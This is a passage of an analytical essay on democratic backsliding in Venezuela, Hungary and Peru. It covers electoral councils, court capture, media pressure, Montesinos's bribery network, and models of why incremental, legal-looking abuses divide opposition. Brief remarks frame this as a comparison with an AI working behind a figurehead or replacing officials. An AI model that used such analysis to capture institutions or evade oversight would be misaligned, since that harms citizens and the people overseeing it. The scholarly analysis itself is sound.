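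By 2021 the government's supporters controlled the Assembly, after an election that most of the opposition had boycotted. The council appointed that year included two opposition members, as part of an effort to bring the opposition back into elections. The Carter Center, a US organisation that has worked on Venezuelan elections since 1998, reports in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) that the council resigned in 2023 with five years of its term left, and that the two opposition members left against their will. The Assembly appointed a new council that August. Its president, Elvis Amoroso, had barred opposition politicians from office when he was comptroller general. In June 2024 a member whom observers considered close to the opposition said that the council's five members had not met for more than two months and that Amoroso was making decisions without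 the others.

### The recall referendum of 2016

Venezuelans can hold a referendum on recalling the president once half the six-year term has passed, if 20 percent of registered voters sign a petition. If the president loses in the first four years of the term, the country holds a new election, but after that the vice-president, whom the president appoints, serves out the term. For Maduro, the cutoff was 10 January 2017. The electoral council could therefore protect the government by delaying the referendum past that date, without rejecting it.

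Venezuela's opposition began seeking a recall referendum against President Nicolás Maduro in the spring of 2016. The National Electoral Council required a preliminary petition signed by 1 percent of voters, or about 200,000 people, and the opposition submitted some 1.8 million signatures in early May. The council rejected around 600,000 of them and made signatories confirm their identity with fingerprints in June. It did not accept that the opposition had met the requirement until August. In September it scheduled the main petition for three days in late October and said that any referendum would take place in 2017. It also required signatures from 20 percent of voters in every state, although the constitution did not require the threshold to be met in each state.

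Even a late referendum would have shown how unpopular Maduro was. On 20 October, less than a week before the main petition was to open, criminal courts in several states annulled the preliminary petition because of alleged fraud. The electoral council suspended the process the same day and never resumed it. No single official had to cancel the referendum, because the judges ruled only on the signatures in their own states and the council could say it was obeying the courts.

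Chávez had faced the same procedure in 2004. The council disputed hundreds of thousands of signatures and the process took months, but the referendum took place that August, and he won it with 59 percent. The delay had given him time to expand popular social programmes. Although the council leaned towards the government, it could let Chávez face the voters because he was likely to win. Under Maduro, however, the economy was collapsing, and opinion polls suggested that he would lose heavily.

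### The presidential election of July 2024

The council tilted the 2024 election against the opposition long before polling day. María Corina Machado had won the opposition's primary with more than 90 percent of the vote, but the authorities did not let her stand. The opposition's second choice could not register because of an unexplained fault in the online system. The council accepted the third choice, Edmundo González, a retired diplomat. Some seven million people had left Venezuela, and strict registration rules kept most Venezuelans abroad from voting.

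Venezuela's voting system itself was good. According to the Carter Center, each machine records a vote electronically and prints a paper slip, which the voter checks and puts in a box. When the polls close, the machine prints a tally sheet of the polling station's totals on security paper, with a digital code that would reveal any alteration. Polling staff and party agents sign it. The machine then sends the totals to Caracas over a closed network and prints more copies for the parties. At more than half the stations, officials also count the paper slips in public and compare the count with the machine's result.

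The weak point came after the machines transmitted their results. Party agents could watch from a control room how many machines had reported, but only three council officials could see the national totals. Those officials also had to decide separately whether to publish the results by polling station, which the council had already declined to do after the 2017 and 2023 votes.

Shortly after midnight, Amoroso announced that Maduro had won 51.2 percent and González 44.2 percent, with 80 percent of the tally sheets received. He called the result irreversible, although Maduro's announced lead was about 704,000 votes and the council's later figures imply that about 2.3 million votes were still uncounted. A second announcement on 2 August raised Maduro's share to 51.9 percent. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by the Colombian observer group MOE, confirms that the council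 had by then issued only these two sets of national totals and no tally sheets.

The council blamed a cyberattack against its website, but the Carter Center points out that it could still have given the parties the figures on a memory stick. The council also cancelled three audits planned for the following days. One would have compared the results stored in a sample of voting machines with the paper slips and the totals received in Caracas.

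Opposition agents and volunteers had meanwhile collected and photographed the tally sheets, and they published online those from 24,533 of the 30,026 polling stations. On these sheets, González had 7,156,462 votes (67.1 percent) and Maduro had 3,241,461 (30.4 percent). The Carter Center checked the opposition's typed-up figures for 100 randomly chosen stations against the photographed sheets and found no copying errors.

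The Carter Center showed that the tally sheets missing from the opposition's publication could not have changed the winner, even if the opposition had published only the sheets it liked. The polling stations with missing sheets had 3,576,544 registered voters. If all of them had voted for Maduro, he would have had 6,818,005 votes and still lost by more than 338,000.

The government also claimed that the sheets were forgeries. But the sheets the Carter Center examined, including several on paper, had all the required security features. The photographs also varied in quality and format, as expected from thousands of people using their own phones. Maduro's party also had agents at polling stations who were entitled to the same sheets, but neither the party nor the council produced any to support the official result. A Carter Center expert told the Organization of American States that the ruling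 party and others "know the truth", according to CBS News' *Independent experts legitimize tally sheets proving Maduro lost presidential election*.

Maduro then turned to the Supreme Tribunal, which declared in August that a forensic examination had confirmed his victory. No opposition representative or independent observer watched the examination. The ruling gave the result a legal form, but the Tribunal published none of the evidence for outsiders to check.

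### Votes, officials and force

Biased rules gave Fidesz two thirds of the seats for about 45 percent of the vote in 2014, when its nearest rival had about a quarter. The rules could not keep Fidesz in power when it won 38.6 percent of the vote and a rival won 53 percent. Orbán's defeat does not show whether he would have accepted a narrow one. Political Capital thinks that Fidesz's claims of Ukrainian and EU interference would have given the party grounds to contest a closer result.

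Maduro kept the presidency with about 30 percent of the votes on the published tally sheets, so a government that controls the count can survive with too little support for biased rules to save it. But he depended on the people who carried out his decisions much more than a government that relies on biased rules does. Very few of them had to falsify anything. Polling staff could do their jobs honestly, and many did, which is how the opposition got its evidence. The officials who could see the national totals had to stay silent or lie, and the justices had to endorse the announced result. Maduro also needed the armed forces, which had deployed more than 230,000 personnel for the election and held the voting machines and paper slips that could have shown who won. When people protested, the security forces made more than 1,500 arrests by 20 August, according to the Venezuelan rights group Foro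 Penal.

Maduro also lost much of the protection that acting through the law had given him. Fidesz had changed Hungary's electoral rules in a published statute, which it could defend by pointing to mixed systems elsewhere. Venezuela's electoral council did not publish the final results in its gazette, although the electoral law required it to. The opposition could prove that González had won, but it could not make the council, the Tribunal or the army act on the proof. Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

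## How media owners, judges and legislators were pressured or paid

Voters can punish a government for capturing a court or an election authority only if they hear about it. In Venezuela, Hungary and Peru, private owners controlled many of the television channels and newspapers that could report it. The Venezuelan and Hungarian governments pressured owners mainly through ordinary state powers, such as granting broadcasting licences and buying advertising. In Peru, the head of the secret police paid owners, judges and legislators in cash and kept the receipts.

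### RCTV's licence

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV) was Venezuela's most watched television station in 2006. As Kronick and Marshall explain in *Collateral Censorship* (2024), it mainly showed soap operas, game shows and comedy, but its popular news and opinion programmes criticised Chávez. A 1987 decree had set broadcasting concessions at twenty years, and RCTV's ran out on 27 May 2007, so the government could take the station off the public airwaves without proving any offence.

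Chávez had been threatening to do this for five years. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights collected his statements in *Case of Granier et al. (Radio Caracas Televisión) v. Venezuela* (2015). In June 2002, two months after a coup briefly removed him from power, he compared broadcasters to a man who gets the state's permission to pipe water to a village and then poisons it. In June 2006 he announced a review of the concessions and said that all the channels had backed the coup. On the same day, his communications minister told reporters that some channels had since changed their editorial line and others had not. Owners could infer that changing theirs might save their licences.

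The president could appoint and dismiss the directors of the regulator, Conatel. In 2002 RCTV asked Conatel to convert its concession to the new form required by the 2000 telecommunications law, and Conatel did not answer for almost five years. RCTV then asked for a renewal in January 2007. In March the responsible minister closed the file, saying the original request had expired.

The government said that it needed the frequency for a public service channel and that RCTV had supported the coup, according to Reuters' *Rights court tells Venezuela to restore opposition TV* (2015). In court, the government also cited several penalties, including an order against late-night advertisements for sex lines, but the judges noted that these were not directly connected to the coup.

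The government had a reasonable legal defence. In *Eyes Wide Shut*, Weisbrot argues that it merely declined to renew a private monopoly over a publicly owned frequency and did not shut anything down. He quotes the head of the Organization of American States, who said the government had the power to do this. The Inter-American Court partly agreed, finding that neither the 1987 decree nor the 2000 law gave RCTV a right to renewal, although the decree gave some preference to broadcasters that had obeyed the law.

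The Court then concluded that the government's real reason for the refusal was to silence critics, which made the refusal an indirect restriction on free expression, as Media Defence reports in *Inter-American court orders RCTV reinstatement*. It ordered Venezuela to restore the concession and return the station's assets. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal called the ruling "unenforceable", according to Martín (2015) in *Court Rules TV Network Shut Down by Chávez Must Be Reinstated*. By then, RCTV had been off the public airwaves for eight years.

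### What Chávez gained and lost

More than 60 percent of Venezuelans had television but no cable, and they lost RCTV overnight. Kronick and Marshall estimated the effect on votes by comparing precincts where most households lost the station with precincts where most kept it through cable. Voting in the two groups had followed parallel trends before 2007, but over the next four elections the first group swung two percentage points further against Chávez. He lost an estimated three to four points among the voters who actually lost RCTV.

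Surveys suggest that viewers were annoyed at losing their programmes. In places where more viewers lost RCTV, opinions of Chávez worsened, but opinions of the economy and of Venezuelan democracy did not. Some viewers also switched to Globovisión, a second opposition channel that broadcast in only part of the country. *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability* (Knight and Tribin, 2022) found that Globovisión's audience grew after RCTV closed, and that support for Chávez fell in places that could receive its signal, relative to places that could not.

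The benefit to Chávez came from the other channels. Kronick and Marshall had language models classify about 4,000 hours of newscasts from 2006 to 2009. After RCTV's closure, the two big commercial channels, Venevisión and Televen, became more favourable to the government and spent less time on crime, relative to Globovisión. Everyone could watch these channels, so comparing precincts can't measure their effect on the vote. Kronick and Marshall say only that this effect may have offset the votes Chávez lost.

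They attribute the change to weaker competition, since a channel with fewer critical rivals loses fewer viewers when it flatters the government. If the closure had frightened all journalists, they argue, newspapers would have changed in the same way, and they did not. But newspapers do not need broadcasting licences, so comparing them with broadcasters cannot separate the effect of weaker competition from the fear of losing a licence. Dozens of other stations were also waiting for renewals, and the Committee to Protect Journalists, in *Static in Venezuela*, found that the threat led some outlets to cut back critical programmes.

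### Fines, newsprint and the sale of Globovisión

Corrales reports that the state regulator Conatel charged Globovisión excessive fees for supposed violations of the media law until 2013, when new owners bought the channel. It then began to censor itself. No television channel broadcast a large opposition march in Caracas in January 2015. Globovisión later gave the opposition leaders' statements five minutes at most, but carried fifteen minutes of a Maduro speech live.

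Newspapers needed foreign currency to buy paper, and the state controlled the supply of that currency. Corrales cites a Reporters Without Borders count of at least 37 newspapers that had to reduce circulation for lack of paper. The government also stopped state agencies from advertising in certain private newspapers and set up public ones, several of which it gave away free. These measures could push a newspaper towards bankruptcy or a sale without any official banning an article.

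By Corrales's count, the independent share of newspapers fell from 100 percent in 1998 to 56 percent in 2014, and the independent share of television channels fell from 88 to 46 percent. But the number of independent channels more than doubled, from 21 to about 48, as the total rose from 24 to 105. Their share fell because the state opened its own channels and because small community stations, which relied heavily on state funding, multiplied. Audience shares would better measure how much criticism Venezuelans could see, since Corrales counts a small-town station the same as RCTV. After Chávez's first nine years, Human Rights Watch still found a vibrant public debate with loud voices on both sides, although it warned that the government had acquired the legal means to curtail it.

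### State advertising in Hungary

Hungary's governing majority created a new broadcasting regulator, the Media Council, in 2010. Between 2010 and 2018, owners friendly to the government benefited from state advertising. The Center for International Media Assistance reported in *Soft Censorship and State Capture in Hungarian Media* (2015) that most of the outlets the government supported through advertising belonged to businesspeople very close to Fidesz. In 2018, owners of pro-government outlets merged them into a single foundation.

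Advertising is a convenient way to pay a newspaper. State-owned companies have ordinary reasons to advertise, and somebody has to choose which papers to use. Favouritism is hard to prove because a company can always say it picked the paper with the right readers.

*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) tested the excuse that state companies chose where to advertise on commercial grounds. If they did, their advertising should resemble that of private companies and should not shift suddenly when a government or a newspaper's owner changes. State companies instead heavily favoured connected newspapers and billboards, and an earlier version of the study found that they did so under right-wing governments but not left-wing ones. *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market in Hungary*, which compares three governments between 2006 and 2017,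 also describes the practice as a powerful tool of political favouritism.

In return, connected newspapers gave the government favourable coverage. The main one covered corruption less than its opposition rival did until its relationship with the government publicly broke down, and then the difference disappeared. Its owner might simply have agreed with the government before the quarrel, so Szeidl and Szucs built a statistical model to separate an owner's ideology from the exchange of favours. They found that both mattered.

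At first, a single investor controlled the favoured media. When he and the government fell out, each stopped doing favours for the other. A government that relies on one friendly owner can lose a whole group of outlets if they fall out. The foundation set up in 2018 reduced that risk because it had no private owner who could take the outlets with him.

### Montesinos and his price list

In Peru, Vladimiro Montesinos handled most of these deals himself, usually in secret and in cash. He had been an army officer until the army dismissed him on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and he then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. After Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, he made Montesinos his adviser and head of the National Intelligence Service, or SIN.

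McMillan and Zoido write in *How to Subvert Democracy* that Montesinos ran Peru in Fujimori's name. Fujimori had no party organisation, and the army had lost prestige in its war against the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. Montesinos had contacts in the army and could bring it and Fujimori together. In Fujimori's first year in office, retired generals warned US intelligence officers that Peru's intelligence service was in effect running the state.

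McMillan and Zoido reconstructed what Vladimiro Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term. They used transcripts of video and audio recordings of 66 of his meetings, signed receipts obtained from a journalist, written contracts, and congressional investigators' reports. They also interviewed former officials and prosecutors. The records for judges are incomplete and often don't show whether a payment was monthly, so those figures are partly guesses.

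| Who was paid | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many Montesinos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 | Three of the five Supreme Court judges on a case |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes in Congress |
| Owners of the three main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels | Every widely watched channel |

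In the 2000 election, Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress. Montesinos recruited twelve opposition members to the party, giving it 63 seats, two more than it needed for a majority. Most of them took monthly payments, and at least one accepted help in court instead. They signed a receipt, a letter asking to join the party, and a promise on their honour. Congressman Mario González Inga promised to take instructions directly from the person who held the document. Montesinos also paid five more members to stay in their own parties and inform on them.

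Under a more elaborate contract with Channel 2, the second-largest television channel, Montesinos paid $500,000 a month and could review each day's news before it aired. The channel could not broadcast anything about candidates or politics without his written approval. Each month, the channel gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he was to destroy once the channel had met its obligations. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day, and later 5 percent.

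Montesinos also paid one smaller channel $50,000 to dismiss two journalists, and the owner of another fired a popular commentator in return for help with business and court cases. A tabloid received $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline. The government became Peru's biggest advertiser and let media companies work off unpaid taxes by running public health advertisements.

### What the prices measure

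McMillan and Zoido calculate that a television owner typically received about a hundred times as much as a legislator, who received somewhat more than a judge. They infer that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos was willing to pay the most to remove it. The factor of a hundred fits Channel 4, the largest channel, which received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 received 25 to 100 times the usual payment to a legislator.

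The difference in bribes partly reflects wealth. A judge might be tempted by two or three times his salary, but a few thousand dollars a month would hardly interest the owner of a television channel. McMillan and Zoido accept this but doubt that it explains the whole difference. The channels were heavily in debt, which is reportedly why their owners took the money.

Bargaining power probably mattered more. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition legislators, so if one asked too much he could approach another. He also bought two more than he needed, so no single legislator could threaten to bring down the majority. But he needed every popular television channel, because one that reported the truth could undo what he had paid the others to achieve. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what control was worth to Montesinos.

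Bargaining power explains the high prices well, but it weakens the inference that McMillan and Zoido draw from them. The price Montesinos paid shows only the minimum he thought control was worth. Even if a hostile Supreme Court would have hurt him as much as hostile television, he would still have paid judges little, because he needed only three on each case and many were willing to take bribes.

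Judges were also cheap to bribe because the government had already weakened the courts. It had created "provisional" judges whom it could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73 percent of the judiciary. That same year, Congress removed three members of the Constitutional Tribunal. The bribes of 1998 to 2000 therefore show the cost of controlling weakened courts, and independent courts might have cost much more.

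Montesinos could also punish an owner who refused to cooperate, but this had drawbacks. In 1997 Channel 2, which Baruch Ivcher then controlled, reported that SIN agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. Ivcher was a naturalised citizen, and only citizens could own a television channel. The Interior Ministry cancelled his citizenship, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a bribe of $19 million six months earlier.

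Ivcher's treatment set off demonstrations in Lima, and Peru's Catholic bishops and the US House of Representatives condemned it. The Inter-American Court took up his case, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from its jurisdiction. The remaining owners could ask for large bribes because Montesinos would want to avoid another such backlash. He had needed a judge's help to take over Channel 2, so controlling the courts was valuable partly because it helped him control television. Ranking the courts and television as separate checks is therefore somewhat artificial.

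McMillan and Zoido partly allow for this. They argue that controlling the media alone was worth something to Montesinos, that controlling the courts as well was worth more, and that controlling the courts without the media was worth nothing. The prices cannot establish the last claim, because they come from a period when he was paying for both.

Their better argument is about how citizens act together. Few people will join a protest unless they expect many others to join, so each of them must know about a crime and also know that everyone else knows. A broadcast that most of the country watches can achieve this, while a judge's ruling usually needs the media to publicise it.

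Montesinos and his allies seem to have believed something similar. He met television executives every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news, and one of his generals said that without television they could do nothing. But they were trying to win an election, when television is most useful to a government. Television was probably the check Montesinos worried about most in those years, but the bribes do not prove that it is the strongest check in every democracy.

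### Why he kept the evidence

Montesinos filmed many of his own crimes and made sure the camera caught people accepting the money. Bribery is illegal, so Peruvian courts probably would not have enforced his contracts, and he needed other ways to make people keep their word. The tapes proved each person's guilt, and he told some of them that he was recording. He could not release a tape without incriminating himself, so the threat was most credible if he was about to lose everything anyway. The recordings also protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss a man able to destroy his presidency.

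A more ordinary reason was that his network included about 1,600 people, and he had to remember whom he had paid and what they had promised. To keep them loyal, he also paid in monthly instalments, so that anyone who defected would lose future income. He tapped the telephones of allies as well as enemies, and blackmailed people with secret films, some made in a brothel where his agents had hidden cameras.

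### September 2000

Anyone who got into the archive could use it against him. His bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape that showed him paying $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, one of the congressmen who had changed sides. It reached two opposition congressmen, Luis Iberico and Fernando Olivera, and Olivera played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000.

Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and reminded them that they would fall with him. But he had never bought Channel N, a small cable channel with tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to the family that owned *El Comercio*, an old and financially healthy newspaper that valued its reputation. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe. Kouri went on television to say that the money was a loan, which probably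 drew more attention to it. The other channels then began to show the tape.

The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela, and a Peruvian court later convicted him of usurping authority. He faced more than fifty further charges, and about 1,600 people from his network faced prosecution.

His payments to the big channels had worked only while no other channel had anything so damaging to show. His failure to control Channel N fits the bargaining argument, because one unbribed broadcaster undid the effect of bribing the others. It also counts against using his payments as a guide to what mattered, since he paid nothing to the channel that ended his power. Either its owners would have refused or he thought it too small to bother with.

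A broadcast does not always bring down a government, either. In the same year, an opposition politician released tapes of President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate voting. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. Fujimori was weaker when the Kouri tape appeared. Peru's economy had grown by only 1.2 percent a year since 1998, and many people believed that he had rigged the election that spring. The Kouri tape was also a video, so Peruvians could see the bribe being paid.

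### What Montesinos depended on

Montesinos's career shows that a person with no elected office and no voters of his own can direct a legislature, courts and broadcasters through the people who hold the posts. He ran the secret police and death squads, but he still needed a president whom voters and the army would accept. Fujimori was popular for much of the decade because Peruvians credited him with defeating the Shining Path and ending hyperinflation. With Fujimori in office, Montesinos could decide military promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen of them had been his classmates at the military academy.

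It is less certain that Fujimori was fully a figurehead, and he may have been closer to a partner. Montesinos boasted that the president did nothing without his knowledge, but he had reason to exaggerate. Fujimori later claimed that he knew nothing of the bribery, which McMillan and Zoido find implausible. Montesinos could not replace Fujimori and lost his own power when Fujimori fell, which is the important point for the comparison with an AI behind a figurehead.

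He also needed a great deal of money, much of it from the state, and he could raise it only while he kept his position. By 2000 he had about $1.1 million a month from the SIN's secret budget to spend as he liked, and the military and the Interior Ministry passed him another $750,000 in unrecorded cash. This would not have covered even his payments to the television owners. He made up the difference from state contracts, arms deals and other illegal business, and his bookkeeper estimated that $8 million to $9 million a month was reaching the SIN by then.

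Secrecy was the hardest of these to maintain, because every new recruit could expose Montesinos. Partial secrecy was enough for a time. Peruvians had suspected corruption for years, and independent newspapers had reported it, but he could deny their stories and have the tabloids smear the journalists. Neither tactic worked against a recording he had made himself.

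## Why legal form weakens resistance

Montesinos had to hide his bribes because they were crimes, while Orbán made his changes in published laws that his opponents could read. This did him little harm, although a 2017 Pew survey that Scheppele (2024) cites in a lecture found that large majorities rejected autocratic rule, even in Hungary and Poland. She also cites a V-Dem finding that 70 percent of major extensions of executive power since 1990 were legal. In half of those cases, leaders reinterpreted existing law instead of passing a new one.

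Using valid law to weaken democracy made it harder for opponents to work together, gave officials a reason to carry out orders, and left foreign institutions little to object to in any single rule.

### Getting opponents to act together

Stopping a leader who abuses his power usually takes many people, and anyone who acts alone suffers for nothing. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, as Fearon (2006) describes it in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a ruler can abuse the rights of either of two groups, and each group then decides whether to challenge him. A challenge hurts the group that makes it and succeeds only if both groups join. The groups can protect themselves if each expects that nobody will help it later if it fails to help the other now. To do this, they have to agree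 on what counts as an abuse.

A calculation simpler than Weingast's or Fearon's models shows why the size of each abuse matters. Suppose there are two groups, and each loses L if an abuse goes through. A group that resists loses c whether or not it succeeds, and it stops the abuse only if the other group also resists. If the chance of that is p, resisting saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile only when p is greater than c/L.

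Let c be 1. A single abuse with an L of 6 is worth resisting if the chance that the other group will join is above 1/6, or about 17 percent. Suppose the ruler instead does the same damage in five steps, each with an L of 1.2. If the groups judge each step by itself, they will resist a step only if they think the chance is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Groups that put the chance at one half would resist the single abuse but none of the five steps, and would end up losing the same 6. If the ruler used ten steps of 0.6, no single step would be worth resisting even if the other group were certain to join, because c would be larger than L.

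In a country of millions the problem is worse, because each citizen can stay at home and hope that others will take the risk. Fearon adds that people may see only how the government treats them personally, and that small protests can go unnoticed. In his model, citizens in this position cannot credibly threaten to rebel unless some public event signals to them all when to act. Regular elections solve this problem because everyone knows when an election is due, and so everyone knows at once if the ruler cancels it or rigs it blatantly. Fearon thinks the weak point is subtle fraud and pressure on the media. He notes that elected rulers commonly undermine democracy in steps too small to signal clearly that it is time to rebel.

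Small steps raise the threshold c/L whether or not they are legal. Legal form helps the ruler mainly by lowering p. A citizen who sees a new court law as an abuse knows that others may see it as an ordinary reform, because parliament passed it and a minister gave a reason for it. Legality can also raise c, because the police can lawfully arrest people who obstruct a valid law.

A law can also divide potential opponents by combining harmful changes with benefits. Turkey's 2010 constitutional amendments let Erdoğan pack the Constitutional Court, but they also made military officers answerable to the law. Scheppele describes the package as having something for everyone to love and hate. Citizens who mainly saw the benefits had no obvious reason to join the opposition.

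Studies of real oppositions report this kind of division. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021), which draws on sixteen cases, concludes that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that defenders of democracy are prepared for obvious threats, such as violent takeovers, but often disagree about whether seemingly legal steps are a threat.

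### Whether citizens would add up the steps

One objection is that citizens can work out the total themselves. If they know that the first step will lead to the other four, they have 6 at stake from the beginning, and the threshold falls back to 1/6. In *Subversion by Stealth* (2019), a chapter of his book *Crises of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski argues that opposition can be effective only if citizens anticipate the cumulative consequences.

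Citizens could also wait for all five steps and then try to reverse them together, but the earlier steps may have made resistance harder. If control of the courts and broadcasters lets the ruler raise c from 1 to 5, the groups again need a chance above 5/6, even though the whole 6 is at stake.

Citizens also can't add up the steps if they don't know how many are coming. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models voters who are unsure what their government intends. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) explains an earlier version of the model, in which the leader is either an "ideologue", who wants new powers only to pursue an extreme policy, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants them for their own sake. Voters see the institutional reform he proposes but not his type. They accept reforms up to a certain size, and this limit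 is higher if voters think autocrats are rare or want big policy changes themselves.

In one possible outcome, both types of leader propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters learn nothing about the leader from his proposal. Voters who firmly oppose authoritarian rule may then re-elect an autocrat and regret it. Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supports the model's implications.

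To add this uncertainty to the earlier numbers, suppose both groups think there is a one in four chance that the leader will go on to the other four steps. Their expected loss at the first step is then 1.2 plus a quarter of 4.8, or 2.4, so each group needs to think the chance that the other will resist is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. This makes them much readier to resist than people who look at each step alone, but they still need two and a half times as much confidence in each other as they would against a single abuse of 6.

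Some measures are hard to classify as democratic or undemocratic, even in hindsight. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic*, Przeworski compares Silvio Berlusconi, who gave Italians abroad the vote in 2006, with Erdoğan, who made it easier for Turks abroad to vote in 2014. Both spoke of extending rights to all citizens, and both obviously wanted more votes. Erdoğan got them, while Berlusconi's measure backfired. Przeworski concludes that neither the motive for such a measure nor its result is a good guide to whether it is democratic.

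A court or an opposition party that understood a reform could warn everyone else. But an opposition party gains office if people rise against the government, so it has a reason to raise false alarms. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Miller in which this incentive grows as citizens become readier to mobilise, and the government responds with more attempts to seize power. A court is usually more believable than a party because its judges would not take office if the government fell. This makes a captured court especially useful to a leader. When Hungary's Constitutional Court upheld the removal of Baka's deputy in 2013, citizens who relied on the court would have concluded that the removal was proper.

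Backsliding can continue even when citizens understand what is happening. *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2019) describes two such cases. In one, some citizens knowingly accept the erosion of democracy because they find the leader much more appealing than his rivals. In the other, citizens oppose the leader, but he persists with backsliding because it is the only way he can stay in office. Legal form explains little about the first case, because those citizens accept the erosion without being deceived.

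### Why officials obey

A new law has no effect until officials apply it. Scheppele calls law "the way that the state talks to itself", meaning to its bureaucrats, judges and soldiers, and adds that law "commands obedience". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described how officials come to treat some commands, and not others, as law.

Hart argued that a legal system depends on a "rule of recognition", a shared test that its officials use to identify valid law. In Hungary, roughly speaking, a statute passes the test if parliament adopted it by the procedure in the constitution. The constitution has authority because judges, civil servants and police officers use it as their test and criticise colleagues who depart from it, not because a higher law grants it. Hart thought that a legal system could exist only if its officials accepted the test as a common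 standard, though ordinary citizens might obey out of habit or fear.

This practice means a leader has to persuade far fewer officials. The staff who processed the Hungarian judges' retirements only had to see that the retirement rule was valid, and did not have to share Orbán's aims or even know them. An official who refused to apply the rule would have broken the law, and a colleague could have done the work instead. Officials thus have a coordination problem much like the citizens', because refusing is safe only if many others refuse too. A valid order also gives them an excuse, as the 2016 court rulings did for Venezuela's electoral council.

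Legal power rests on what officials do, so it can pass from one body to another without any change in the constitution's text. In Venezuela in 2016, state bodies followed the Supreme Tribunal instead of the elected Assembly. The constitution alone could not settle the matter, because officials first had to choose whose reading of it to accept. Hart similarly observed that when courts decide unforeseen questions about a country's most basic rules, their authority to do so may rest only on everyone accepting the decision afterwards. Peru is a more extreme case, where officials were soon applying the constitution that followed Fujimori's illegal closure of Congress.

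It is hard to know how much of this obedience came from respect for valid law, since officials also had salaries and careers to protect. A law's validity also doesn't settle whether an official should obey it. Hart held that a person could recognise a rule as law and still think it too wicked to obey. Human officials can make that judgement, but software that replaced them might not.

Using formal powers has a drawback for leaders, because officials who obey the office will also obey its next holder. Grillo and colleagues summarise a 2018 model by Howell and Wolton that compares formal and informal ways of gaining power. A leader who expands his powers formally incurs a loss, and a rival who wins the next election can use them too. Informal expansion involves no such loss, but another institution may block it. Formal powers can sometimes help the leader win votes, because voters who mostly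 like his policies may keep him in office for fear of what his rival would do with the same powers.

### Inspecting one rule at a time

Foreign courts and monitors can usually object only to particular rules, so they can miss the harmful combinations of acceptable rules that Scheppele warns about. She calls a state built from such combinations a "Frankenstate". Its government can defend each rule by naming a respectable democracy that has it, although no democracy has them all.

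Before Orbán changed anything, Hungary's single chamber could amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, and the electoral system gave the winning party a large bonus in seats. This combination was dangerous because it could let one party amend the constitution alone. Portugal's single chamber can also amend the constitution by two thirds, but its elections are proportional, and no party has ever won that many seats. French elections often give the winner a large bonus, but amending the constitution normally requires the Senate's agreement too. A monitor who compared Hungary's amendment rule with Portugal's and its elections with France's might have found nothing unusual.

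That combination can help an autocrat even if nobody designed it to, but Scheppele thinks Orbán's government built later ones deliberately. She says it was "by design" that the 2011 constitution did not look terrible on its face, because the world was paying attention. The government put the details in more than 50 "cardinal laws" on subjects such as the courts, elections and the media, which later parliaments could change only by a two-thirds vote. Many democracies protect a few important laws this way. In Hungary, the rule meant Fidesz could preserve its arrangements with only a third of the seats.

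European institutions were poorly equipped to judge how these rules worked together. The European Commission's case about the judges' retirement age, for instance, did not cover who had appointed the new judges or what else the government was doing to the courts.

Judging rules one at a time has advantages, because a government can see which rule it has broken and how to fix it, and a court can apply the same standard to every country. A monitor who condemns a combination of rules has to predict how they will interact, and the government can dismiss the prediction as prejudice. The European Parliament did eventually judge Hungary as a whole, declaring it an electoral autocracy in September 2022, twelve years after Orbán's victory.

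### Breaches that everyone can see

An open breach can give opponents a common signal, as the Kouri tape did in Peru. Fearon cites Ukraine in the winter of 2004–05, when domestic and foreign monitors reported electoral fraud. Their reports prompted mass protests that unseated the incumbents. Monitors are most useful when they agree, but Fearon notes Thomas Carothers's warning that the growing number of monitoring groups often produces confused signals. Proof that an AI was making an official's decisions might also unite people, if enough of them believed it.

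Valid laws can also provide a common signal if a government proposes enough of them at once. In spring 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's government in Israel tried to weaken the courts through rapid legislation, and huge protests followed. Scheppele contrasts Erdoğan, who moved step by step over many years, with Orbán, who attacked all of Hungary's independent institutions at once. The argument about small steps therefore fits Turkey better than Hungary. Hungarians protested in March 2013 under the slogan "The constitution is not a toy", but Orbán had enough votes to pass the Fourth Amendment anyway. His seats in parliament and the obedience of officials probably mattered more than any confusion among his opponents.

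Even an undeniable breach may not provoke enough resistance to stop a ruler. In the model, the tally sheets that Venezuela's opposition published in 2024 raised p, but the arrests of protesters raised c. Once c exceeds 6, an abuse of 6 is not worth resisting, however many others are sure to join. When Fujimori openly closed Peru's Congress, most Peruvians approved, so they saw no loss to resist.

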